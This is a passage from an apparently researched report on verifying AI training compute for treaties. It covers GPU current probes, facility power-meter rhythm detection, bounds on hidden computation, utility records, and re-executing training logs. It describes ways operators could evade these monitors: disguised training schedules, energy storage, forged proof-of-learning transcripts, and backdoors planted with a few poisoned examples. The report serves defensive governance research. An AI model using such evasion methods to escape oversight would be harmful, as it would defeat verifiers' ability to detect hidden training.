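With a short baseline from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the text generation that Kimpson recorded on other days, so he recommends recording the baseline over several sessions. Each new kind of workload also needs its own baseline. When he left prompt processing out of the baseline, the monitor flagged all of it.

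Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could run the declared work on its own, physically secured chips and record the signal there. The operator then could not contaminate the baseline. But the recordings would have to carry over from one set of chips to another, and the classifiers failed at this. A backdoor in the verifier's chips could also falsify the recordings. Kimpson points out that nuclear disarmament has a similar problem. Inspectors can compare warheads with a template, but they first have to establish that the template is a real warhead.

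### From one alarm to 10,000 GPUs

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds tolerable until a verifier has to watch a whole data centre. If the same rate held for each of 10,000 GPUs, the number of alarms would be

$$\frac{10{,}000}{8.8}\approx 1{,}100\ \text{per hour}$$

or about 27,000 a day. In under three hours, this one data centre would produce about as many alarms as the IAEA carried out verification activities in the whole of 2024.

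The estimate is very rough because it is based on a single false alarm. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, observing one gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 5.6 for the expected number. For 10,000 GPUs, that is about 30 to 6,300 alarms an hour. A verifier could perhaps handle the lower figure with automatic follow-up checks, but not the upper one.

The figure of 1,100 alarms an hour mostly reflects idle GPUs, because idling accounted for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and the one alarm came during that time. The test day contained only 28.5 minutes of honest text generation and no prompt processing. The monitor raised no alarm in those 28.5 minutes, but Kimpson calculates that this is compatible with up to 6.3 alarms an hour. On 10,000 busy GPUs, that would be up to 63,000 an hour.

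Recording more data would settle much of this at modest expense. A verifier needs about 3,000 GPU-hours of honest work without an alarm, or one day on 125 GPUs, to show with 95% confidence that a GPU raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours. Even at one false alarm per 1,000 hours, 10,000 GPUs would produce ten an hour.

A verifier could also ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would use many chips at once. This helps only if false alarms on different chips are independent. A software update that slightly changed the signal on every chip would look like a coordinated violation, and a test on one GPU cannot show how often that would happen.

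### What one GPU leaves open

Both studies used a single GPU, whereas developers train their largest models on many thousands. Those chips have regular lulls while they exchange results, which would change each chip's current in ways neither study measured. This may well make training easier to recognise, but that is a guess.

The models were also small. Gargiulo and Kulp's largest had 21 billion parameters, and Kimpson's only one had 168 million. His declared work was idling and serving that one model, while a commercial operator may serve dozens under constantly changing demand. He did not test how much longer it would take to record a baseline for such an operator, or whether training could go undetected within so varied a baseline.

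Kimpson also did not try diluted LoRA, the most successful disguise in the earlier study, so his near-perfect results do not cover it. None of his evaders adjusted its methods in response to the detector. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests of on-chip telemetry, detection fell furthest when the evader could study the classifier, and there is no obvious reason a current probe would be immune.

### Probes, seals and inspectors

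The probe itself is fairly cheap. Saelig's *Rogowski AC Current Probes*, a retail listing, offers laboratory probes from the same maker as Kimpson's at $1,048 each. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a proposal for a follow-up to the telemetry study, budgets $150 for a coil and $200 for a digitiser with several channels. At one per GPU, the coils alone would cost between $1.5 million and $10.5 million for 10,000 GPUs. That is 0.5% to 3.5% of the cost of the chips at $30,000 per GPU, a price Baker and colleagues use.

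The number of sensors is a bigger obstacle. Baker and colleagues expect accurate accounting may need one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. Measuring each chip precisely may also require changing the server so that a sensor can sit between the chip and its power supply. Kimpson's probe, for instance, missed the current that the GPU draws through its slot on the circuit board.

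The recordings are also large. At Kimpson's sampling rate, each GPU would produce about 35 gigabytes a day, and 10,000 GPUs would produce 350 terabytes. The verifier would have to analyse most of this data on site and then delete it. The developer would probably prefer this anyway, because the recordings might reveal information about a model.

Baker and colleagues recommend putting the probes in tamper-evident packaging, or tamper-proof packaging where possible, and using cameras and inspections to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Inspectors would read the probes' logs on site under the owner's supervision. The owner could take apart a random sample of probes to check that they contain nothing designed for spying.

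Koopmanschap and Barten include power measurements in a much more intrusive arrangement that gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. A state that has accepted this could also accept the probes. Kimpson and colleagues think realistic agreements will rarely allow such close access to GPUs, so they moved the meter to the building's electricity supply.

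## A power meter for the whole data centre

A meter on a data centre's supply cable measures the total power drawn by its chips, cooling, networking and storage. A verifier could use the readings to look for training or to estimate how much computing was done. Research so far suggests that a modest meter would detect most large training runs but would give only a rough limit on how many operations the chips could have performed.

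### The rhythm of a training run

The roughly once-a-second rhythm mentioned in the first section comes from synchronous training, the usual method for large models. All the GPUs work from the same version of the weights, so none can start the next step until all have exchanged results. Their power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange. Kimpson and colleagues assume that a step takes between two-thirds of a second and two seconds, and that computing takes up 55–80% of that time.

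Because the GPUs pause together, their dips in power add up. If 10,000 GPUs each vary by one watt in unison, the building's power draw varies by 10,000 watts. If they vary independently, most of the variation cancels and the total moves by only about 100 watts. Synchronised training therefore stands out more clearly as the number of GPUs grows.

The rhythm's tempo varies because every step waits for the slowest GPU. One overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. This makes training harder to detect with a simple test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency. In simulations, such a test detected 98% of training runs with a steady tempo, 59% when the tempo typically varied by 0.1 cycles per second, and 23% when it varied by 0.4.

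Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For every frame, they calculate how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies. They then look for a path through the frames that stays on strong fluctuations without jumping about, and give it the score

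$$V=\frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}L_{k_j,j}-\lambda\sum_{j=2}^{N}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of frames, and $k_j$ is the index of the path's frequency in frame $j$, counting up from the lowest. $L_{k_j,j}$ is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the fluctuation's strength at that frequency and the median strength in the same frame. The penalty $\lambda$, which they set to 1, applies to each step the path takes up or down in frequency. There are about $10^{49}$ possible paths, but the standard Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

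Training scores highly because the path can bend as training's tempo changes. Inference also makes the power fluctuate, but requests constantly join and leave the queue, so no slowly changing path stays on strong fluctuations for long. In one simulated example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

The tracker detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, at a 1% false-alarm rate, when the operator did not try to hide them. It detected every run when the tempo drifted by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% at the largest drift tested, 1.5 cycles per second. A benchmark given the exact statistical properties of both training and inference, which no real verifier would have, detected every run.

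This performance requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when the meter took 20 readings a second but averaged each over a full second. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. These rates are far lower than those of the current probes in the previous section, which took hundreds of thousands or millions of readings a second.

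### Attempts to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues assume an evader who knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification, but cannot tamper with the meter. They tested eight ways of disguising the training schedule across 46 settings. Seven of the eight hid a large share of training from the simple fixed-frequency tests, but the tracker still detected training in at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of the 46 settings.

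Two of the three exceptions inserted random idle time between steps. At best this hid 24% of windows, and the run took about 2.6 times as long. The only strategy that hid most windows varied the amount of computing in each step so much that no regular rhythm remained. One version hid 55% and another hid 73%.

Neither version slowed the processing of training data, but both made the model learn less from it. A larger batch gives a better estimate of how to change the weights, but with diminishing returns, so batches of very uneven size waste computing. Kimpson and colleagues measured this waste by training a model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. To reach the same quality as ordinary training, the version that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more computing, and the version that hid 73% needed 93% more. When they tuned the training settings separately for the evader and for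 ordinary training, the extra computing needed by the version that hid 73% fell to 81%.

If an 81% penalty also applied to large models, a run that would normally occupy 10,000 GPUs for 100 days would need them for 181 days. Whether it does apply is the least certain part of the result, because the largest models have thousands of times more parameters than the test model and use much larger batches. Kimpson and colleagues also searched only a limited range of schedules, so a disguise with a smaller penalty may exist.

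### Combining windows over a day

A large training run lasts for weeks or months, so an evader has to escape detection repeatedly. Acting on every suspicious window would lead to the daily false accusations described in the first section, so Kimpson and colleagues use a test that combines the windows and keeps the overall false-alarm rate fixed however long the verifier watches.

For each window, the verifier calculates $p$, roughly the share of honest windows that score at least as high. It converts $p$ into a factor

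$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

and multiplies the factors from successive windows. An ordinary window with $p=0.5$ gives a factor of about 0.7 and lowers the product. A suspicious window with $p=0.01$ gives a factor of 5. The verifier raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

At an honest site, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, and the factor then averages exactly 1. The product therefore does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. A verifier who watched 1,000 honest data centres would expect at most one false accusation in total. In 2,000 simulated days of honest work, the test raised three alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

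The test was then applied to 200 simulated runs with each version of the disguise. Within six hours, it detected every run that used the version hiding 55% of windows. For the version hiding 73%, it detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would probably have stayed hidden indefinitely, because their tempo happened to suit the disguise. Their windows looked almost the same as honest ones, and the product did not tend to grow.

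The guarantee also assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. At a real site, one persistent source of interference could raise the scores for weeks, and the product would keep growing even though nobody was training a model.

### Simulated power and real buildings

All the detection rates come from simulated power readings. Kimpson and colleagues took the training part of the simulation from an earlier model, whose parameters come from published measurements of GPUs and data centres. They built the inference part themselves from descriptions of how AI services schedule requests. Every false-alarm rate depends on the inference part, which they have not checked against recordings.

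Recordings from real GPUs partly support the training model. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) analysed the power draw of 16 H100s while they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model. Together, the GPUs drew about 11 kilowatts for 5.7 seconds, then about 8.6 kilowatts for 4.5 seconds, with their individual power draws changing almost perfectly in step. The swing was 21–22% of the GPUs' power but only about 9% of the estimated total load, which included cooling and other equipment. Parshall says that AI wrote the appendices containing this analysis and most of the paper's details about meters, so those figures deserve an independent check.

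The training in the recordings also repeated too slowly for the tracker's search range. It repeated about every 10 seconds, or 0.1 times a second, whereas the tracker searches between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. A verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames, but the method would still not cover training in which the GPUs do not keep in step.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated five loads that involve no training but have a similar rhythm, including the oscillation of a faulty power controller and inference requests that arrived in a regular cycle. Even a more elaborate classifier using eight features of the signal labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time. A real A100's own power management produced an oscillation at 0.31–0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied.

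Some ordinary AI services may cause the same problem. Servers that only process prompts, or that run a model on a large file of questions overnight, may repeat the same cycle of computing and data transfer. An alarm therefore shows only that a building contains a large load with a regular cycle, and the verifier needs other evidence to establish that the load is training. A verifier could list the frequencies that produce false signals at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but it would need access to the equipment, and an operator who knew the list could exploit it.

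Energy storage that flattens the load is a more serious difficulty, and the simulations do not include it. Data centres may install such equipment for legitimate reasons, because the rapid swings in power draw from training also cause problems for the electricity grid. The verifier could place another meter between the store and the chips. It could also measure the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But if the store is inside the server racks, the verifier has to move its meters much closer to the chips.

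### Why an energy total fits many amounts of computing

Many rules would require knowing how much computing was used for training, not only whether training took place. The EU's threshold, for example, is $10^{25}$ operations. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies widely, which makes it difficult to work out the number of operations from a power meter's readings.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by the same three researchers, describes a chip's power as

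$$P=rF+P_0$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy per operation and $P_0$ is the overhead, the power that the chip draws even when it isn't computing. The meter shows only $P$. Suppose that a chip spends 100 joules on computing. At 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, it has carried out 50 trillion operations. At 1 picojoule, it has carried out 100 trillion. The meter reading is the same in both cases.

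In tests on an A100, the energy used per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25. The number format had the largest effect. Calculations on 32-bit numbers, which have more digits, used about 13 times as much energy as calculations on 8-bit numbers. The values of the numbers changed energy use by a factor of almost two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied data. The chip's voltage should add a further factor of about 1.5, but the researchers could not control it and took that figure from general knowledge of chips.

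A more accurate meter would not solve this. According to Parshall, revenue meters for large commercial customers are typically accurate to within 0.1% or 0.2%, and an error that small is negligible compared with a twofold uncertainty in the energy per operation.

### The bound on hidden computing

The paper turns this uncertainty into an upper limit on undeclared work. The verifier knows how many operations the operator declared and assumes that they took place, which it has to check by other means. It does not know exactly how much energy they used. If the energy per declared operation could be anywhere between $r_{\text{lo}}$ and $r_{\text{hi}}$, the total energy an honest operator would use also has a range, and uncertainty about the overhead widens it.

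A reading near the top of that range has two possible explanations. The declared work may have been expensive, or it may have been cheap and the remaining energy may have gone into operations that nobody declared. Dividing the width of the range by the lowest possible energy per hidden operation gives the largest amount of hidden computing that the energy total cannot rule out:

$$\beta_{\text{energy}}=h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}}+b$$

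The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\beta_{\text{energy}}$ is the possible hidden computing as a share of the machine's full capacity over the same period.
- $h$ is the declared utilisation, the share of that capacity which the declared work takes up.
- $r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}}$ is the spread in energy per declared operation.
- $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the lowest energy per hidden operation.
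- $b$ is the overhead term: the uncertainty about overhead energy, divided by $r_{\text{hidden}}$ and by the machine's full capacity in operations.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. If declared work takes up a share $h$ of the machine's capacity, only $1-h$ remains. The full bound is therefore the smaller of the two limits:

$$\beta=\min\left[\beta_{\text{energy}},\ (1-h)\,\gamma\right]$$

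The factor $\gamma$ is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. It equals 1 if both use the same number format, and 2 if an A100 does its declared work with 16-bit numbers and its hidden work with 8-bit numbers.

Take some invented values: a declared utilisation of 0.5, a spread of 0.4 picojoules, a lowest hidden cost of 0.5 picojoules and an overhead term of 0.05. Then

$$\beta_{\text{energy}}=0.5\times\frac{0.4}{0.5}+0.05=0.45$$

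With $\gamma=1$, the spare capacity is 0.5, so energy sets the limit. The verifier cannot rule out hidden computing equal to 45% of the machine's capacity.

If the declared utilisation rises to 0.8, the energy limit rises to 0.69, because more declared work means more uncertainty about its energy use. But only 0.2 of the capacity remains, so the bound falls to 0.2. With no declared work, only the overhead term of 0.05 is left. The meter is therefore less informative about a partly busy machine than about one that is idle or full.

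### What the A100 measurements give

For the main estimate, the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which narrows the energy per declared operation to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The lowest measured energy for a hidden operation was 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead was uncertain by 41 watts. With these values, the bound reaches its maximum of 1.16 at a declared utilisation of 42%.

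A value above 1 is possible because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, and the chip can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast. If the verifier could assume that hidden work also used 16-bit numbers, as training of the most advanced models probably would, the maximum would fall to 0.66.

The 1.16 figure is a worst case that may never occur, because it combines the least favourable value of every uncertain quantity. To find out how much of the uncertainty is real, the researchers compared two runs with the same declared work and almost the same total energy. One run included extra operations equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, yet its energy stayed within the range the verifier would have to accept as honest. The true ambiguity on this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

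Additional knowledge can reduce the uncertainty considerably. Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows besides the energy total | Bound on hidden computing |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work needs, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work would resemble one of two measured language-model workloads | 0.071 |
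| The overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The reduction to 0.34 depends on the verifier also knowing the chip's clock speed, which is linked to its voltage. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1, because the verifier's chip may have run at a different voltage. No independent way to observe the clock is ready for use, although an antenna beside the server rack might eventually work. The 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's chip uses almost the same energy per operation as the operator's. Energy use agreed within 2–3% across four A100s, but the researchers did not compare different types of chip.

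The drop to 0.071 comes from assuming that a violator would want useful results. The operations that used the least energy in the measurements multiplied zeros, which produces nothing useful. Operations in a real language model with 8-bit numbers used at least 2.53 picojoules each, five times as much, so the same unexplained energy could power only a fifth as many. The researchers measured only two configurations of one model and do not claim that all useful computing uses this much energy.

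Even a bound of 0.059 can allow a large amount of undeclared computation in a data centre. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the same bound applied to each of 100,000 A100s, 90 days of readings would leave room for about $1.4\times10^{25}$ undeclared operations, more than the EU threshold. At the demonstrated 0.41, the figure would be about $10^{26}$.

That calculation is only an illustration, because the paper does not extend its bound to many chips. A data centre's operator decides how to spread the declared work among its chips, which adds uncertainty. The experiments also used the chip's own energy counter instead of an outside meter. A facility meter would include cooling and power supply losses, making the overhead even less certain.

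### Detecting training and counting operations

The two papers reach such different conclusions because they use different parts of the same recording. The tracker subtracts the average power and then compares each frequency with the others in the same frame, which keeps the pattern but discards the total energy. The bound on hidden computing uses only the total. A meter can therefore be good for detecting training but poor for estimating the number of operations.

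This affects which rules a meter could support. If an operator has promised to run no large training at all, a persistent rhythm is a reason to investigate, whatever the size of the run. The rhythm is much less useful if the rule permits training below a threshold because, as Kimpson and colleagues note, permitted fine-tuning and small training runs would also trigger the detector. The verifier would then have to estimate the size of each run from the energy total, which has a wide margin of error.

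Baker and colleagues suggest instead using electricity meters only to measure how many hours the chips were active, which avoids converting energy into operations. The verifier then compares that figure with the hours the declared work should have taken if the operator had run it as efficiently as possible. If 1,000 chips were active for a day, or 24,000 chip-hours, and the declared work needed only 18,000, the operator would have to explain the other 6,000.

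The weakness of this method is that an honest but inefficient operator leaves the same gap. Baker and colleagues report that chips perform from less than 1% to around 90% of their theoretical maximum computation, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well engineers have adapted one to the other. If a verifier assumes high efficiency, it will accuse some honest operators, but assuming low efficiency leaves room for hidden work. The signature check in the previous section, which compares a chip's current with recordings of its declared work, could supply some of the missing information.

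### What existing electricity meters record

Data centres already have meters for billing, and these measure fast enough to detect training. A modern meter may sample the voltage and current thousands of times a second, but it immediately adds the results to a running total and discards the samples. Parshall found that meters for commercial customers in the United States usually store one figure every 15 minutes. A typical large training run would go through several hundred steps or more in that time, and none of them can be seen in the average.

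Meters that store such intervals are now common. In 2025, about 85% of the 20.7 million commercial meters in the United States and 81% of the roughly one million industrial meters were smart meters that could do this, up from 62% and 58% in 2020. Their records show a site's energy use, its peak demand and any long interruptions. A verifier could use them to check an operator's declared electricity consumption, but not to determine what the chips were doing.

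Some installed equipment could do more. One high-end meter can store a reading every three seconds and transmit 3,000 samples a second. Newer smart meters calculate the power every second, which is too slow for the tracker, but they can run programs that the utility installs remotely. In principle, such a program could look for the rhythm in the fast samples and send only its result. These meters made up about 4% of US smart meters in 2021, and an industry forecast puts their share above 25% by 2030.

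The communication link often limits how frequently readings can be collected more than the sensor does. Many utilities collect readings through wireless networks in which meters relay each other's data, and these networks cannot carry continuous fast recordings from every customer. Parshall found no US utility that collected readings more than once a second from commercial meters outside pilot projects. But giving a few hundred large data centres dedicated connections would be a small undertaking.

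Data centres that generate their own electricity leave other records. Power plant operators in the United States report their plants' generation to the federal Energy Information Administration every month, and grid operators meter whatever a site exports. Monthly totals are useful for checking that a site's declared supply is complete, but they are far too coarse to reveal anything about training.

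### Looking for undeclared sites

Verifiers can also use interval records to look for training in buildings they do not know about, which a meter at a known facility would miss. Developers can divide a training run among many small sites that exchange updates only occasionally. Parshall estimates how well US electricity records would reveal these sites, using clusters of 16 H100s as the smallest case. A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, would leave clusters up to that size unregistered.

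Such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households, so it would be conspicuous in a home. Among commercial buildings, about 943,000 of 5.9 million use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but most of them use much less at night, while training continues around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load of at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load nearly as steady as a training cluster's. Such sites are few enough that an inspector could visit all of them.

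Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that a typical site drew 20–40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount customers' meters recorded. This and other measures cut the theft by more than 80%.

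A cluster behind the meter of a much larger customer is harder to find. Parshall assumes that an increase of more than a fifth in a customer's load would attract attention, which leaves about 235,000 sites in the United States where 16 GPUs might go unnoticed. The verifier would then have to rely on random inspections. The IAEA's sampling formula, which the first section applied to broken seals, also applies here:

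| Size of the training run | Hidden 16-GPU sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one within two years |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ operations | 13 | about 24,000 |
| $10^{26}$ operations | 131 | about 2,600 |
| $10^{27}$ operations | 1,313 | about 270 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and finding any one of them exposes the violation. For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency OSHA conducts about 30,000 inspections a year. The table assumes that every inspector who visits a site with hidden GPUs finds them. If inspectors found them only half the time, the figures for runs spread over many sites would roughly double.

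The estimates cover only sites that use the public grid, in a country whose electricity records the verifier can trust. A government that wanted to hide its own training could alter the utility's records or power the site with a private generator. For a treaty between rival states, utility data therefore has the same weakness as chip telemetry, because it reaches the verifier through the party under inspection.

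Using customers' records also raises privacy concerns. Sacramento's public utility gave police lists of customers who used unusually large amounts of electricity, to help them find cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued. US law protects businesses less than households against such searches, so a programme limited to commercial meters may be easier to defend.

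### The cost of a dedicated meter

Kimpson and colleagues give no price for their meter, but its technical requirements are modest, and a site might need only one per supply cable instead of one per chip or server rack.

Twenty readings a second, at two bytes each, would come to about 3.5 megabytes a day for an entire data centre. The probe that Kimpson clamped to a single GPU produced 10,000 times as much data. The verifier could therefore send the readings to its own office instead of analysing them on site. Slow readings of a whole building's power probably also reveal less about a model than fast readings from one chip, so developers may be more willing to accept them.

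Setting the alarm threshold would take longer than installing the meter. Kimpson and colleagues compared each window with 5,000 simulated windows of honest work. The verifier would have to replace these with real recordings, and collecting 5,000 five-minute windows at one site takes more than 17 days. During that time, as with the current probe, it would need assurance that nobody was training a model there. It would also have to repeat the recordings after major changes to the site's equipment or services.

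The remaining expense is securing the site's electrical layout. Inspectors have to look for hidden cables and generators, as with the probes, but also for energy stores. They can do much of this without touching a GPU or seeing any code, which is the main practical advantage over a probe on every chip.

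## Training logs checked by re-running part of the work

A power meter leaves a wide margin for how much computing a training run used, whereas a training log can give the figure almost exactly. The log lists the data, the order in which the model saw it, and the settings. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 1.6 billion weights that trains on 400 billion tokens uses about

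$$6\times1.6\times10^{9}\times4\times10^{11}\approx4\times10^{21}$$

operations, or 0.04% of the EU's threshold. The difficulty is that the developer writes the log. The usual proposal for checking it is re-execution: the verifier repeats a small part of the training and looks at whether it gives the recorded result.

### Snapshots from the chips, a transcript from the developer

Yonadav Shavit worked this idea into a scheme for governments in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. It works as follows:

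1. Firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. A hash of the weights is enough and takes less space.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights).
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect their snapshots. The developer has to show where in its transcripts each snapshot belongs.
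4. The verifier re-runs some segments of the transcript, a segment being the training between two checkpoints, to see whether the first checkpoint really leads to the second.

The snapshots matter because they don't come from the developer. If someone secretly trained a model on an inspected chip, the chip will hold a hash that matches none of the declared transcripts. The scheme also needs a complete register of chips.

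Researchers have since made more progress with the transcript than with the snapshots. In 2025 Scher and Thiergart estimated that logging weights on individual chips was one to five years away. They would like the chip to sign each snapshot, but think logging is probably worth trying even on existing chips. Shavit also left open how to prove that no other transcript could have led to the observed weights, and much of the later work is about that problem.

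### What chained hashes protect

A developer might want to rewrite its log once it learns what the inspectors are interested in. A hash chain makes such edits visible. If $x_i$ is the content of entry $i$, its hash is

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,x_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Every hash therefore depends on all the entries before it. Changing the fifth of 1,000 entries changes its own hash and the 995 that follow, and a verifier who already holds the last hash will notice.

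The verifier has to hold a hash from the log before any entry is altered. A developer who had the only copy of the log could change an entry and recompute the whole chain, and the new chain would look as consistent as the old one. If the developer gives the verifier its latest hash every evening, it can rewrite at most one day of entries without being detected.

An unbroken hash chain doesn't guarantee that the log is true. If the first entry misstates the starting weights, the log is wrong from the beginning even though every later hash is correct. Deleting an entry after the handover breaks the chain, but leaving an event out from the start does not. A recorder outside the servers would help, because the developer would not choose what it records.

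Another option is for someone other than the developer to write the log. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that runs the training job itself, then hashes and signs the data, settings and finished model. The platform handles only fairly simple models for tables and images, and the verifier has to trust whoever runs it.

Hashes can also show where two records of a training run first differ. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), an auditor repeats the whole run. The trainer and the auditor each arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left. If the two top hashes differ, the auditor follows the differing hashes down the tree to the first checkpoint on which the two runs disagree. This takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints, and a judge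 then re-runs only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint.

### How many segments to re-run

Repeating every run in full would be the safest check, but a government would then need as much computing as all the developers together, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. So the verifier takes a sample. If a share $f$ of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

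$$P=1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f=1\%$ and $n=300$ this is about 95%. The same formula applies to the choice of chips in Shavit's scheme. If a secret run used 1,000 of 100,000 chips, and each saved a snapshot during the run, inspecting 300 chips at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip from the secret run.

The formula assumes that the developer commits to the whole log before the verifier chooses which segments to check, and that the developer cannot predict the choice. It also assumes that false segments always fail the check and honest ones always pass, which is the hardest condition to meet. Because it assumes an unlimited supply of segments, the IAEA's formula from the first section is more exact for a short log and gives a somewhat smaller sample.

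Because the sample size depends on $f$ and not on the length of the run, an audit gets cheaper as the developer divides the run more finely. But each division needs a checkpoint. Take a model with a trillion weights and 12 bytes of stored data per weight: four for the weight itself and eight for two running averages that common training methods also need. One checkpoint is then 12 terabytes. If 1% of the segments are false and the verifier wants a 95% chance of finding one, the trade-off looks like this:

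| Segments in the run | Storage for checkpoints | Share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 petabytes | 26% |
| 10,000 | 120 petabytes | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 petabytes | 0.3% |

The hashes themselves are negligible. At 32 bytes each, 100,000 of them fill 3.2 megabytes.

Re-running a sample of segments is unlikely to catch a small falsehood. If 10 of 100,000 segments are false, re-running 300 finds at least one about 3% of the time. Even so few false segments may do harm. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a few data points can plant a backdoor in a model, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A sample can give good assurance about how much computing a run used and what most of the data was, but very little about a few poisoned examples.

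### Forged proofs

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first scheme for checking training by partial re-execution, though its purpose was to let the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it. The owner logs checkpoints and the batches of data used between them. A verifier repeats a few steps and accepts the proof if the resulting weights are close enough to the logged ones. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training the model, because working backwards from the finished weights is no easier than training forwards.

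Other researchers then found ways to make false proofs pass. Part of the trouble was that a forger can exploit the verifier's tolerance for small differences, which is needed because re-running honest training rarely gives exactly the same numbers.

This leaves more room for manipulation when checkpoints are further apart. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, manipulated the training of three models as far as a proof-of-learning check would allow, and counted how often they changed a chosen answer. They succeeded in 0%, 2% and 60% of attempts when the check covered every step, and in 100%, 11% and 100% when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. The options in the storage table that need the least storage are therefore also the least secure, at least with this way of comparing weights.

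Regulators also have reason not to rely on the 2021 scheme because it is meant to stop forgers who want to spend less than an honest developer would, and a developer hiding what it trained on might be willing to spend more. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, which they call proof of training data. The transcript must be faithful, meaning that the declared training really produces the checkpoints, and unique, meaning that the developer cannot find a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same final weights. Baker and colleagues would make this easier by accounting for the operator's computing capacity, to limit how much is available for forgery.

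Choi and colleagues tie the randomness in training to the data, so that the developer can't adjust the dataset afterwards to fit weights it already has. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, and both are determined by a number called the seed. The developer has to calculate the seed from a hash of the entire dataset. Changing one bit of one example gives a different seed, and so different starting weights and an unrelated order.

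For faithfulness they found a test cheap enough to apply to every segment. It uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For a data point $d$ and checkpoint $W$, the memorisation score is

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on unseen data}-\text{loss on }d$$

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts. In an honest transcript, the score for a segment's data jumps at the checkpoint directly after that segment and then fades. If the checkpoint is made up, or the model never saw the data, the jump is missing. Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computing used for training. The effect was visible in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and became clearer in larger models, up to a billion parameters, though it seemed to weaken near the end of training.

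Together with selective re-running, these methods dealt with all the practical forgeries published by then. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that gaps remain. The memorisation test can only examine data the developer has declared, so it does not reveal undeclared data. Re-running a segment can reveal such data, but the verifier has to pick the right segment, and a modest addition in a few segments can escape detection. When Su and colleagues tested small manipulations of this kind, a version of the memorisation check stopped none of them, and 86% succeeded both with and without the check.

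The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The run itself generates the training data, so the developer cannot hash it beforehand. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now a standard later stage in training a language model.

### When honest re-runs disagree

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation with fractional numbers, so the order in which they add matters. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with four products:

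$$65504\times1\;+\;1\times0.001\;-\;65504\times1\;+\;1\times0.001$$

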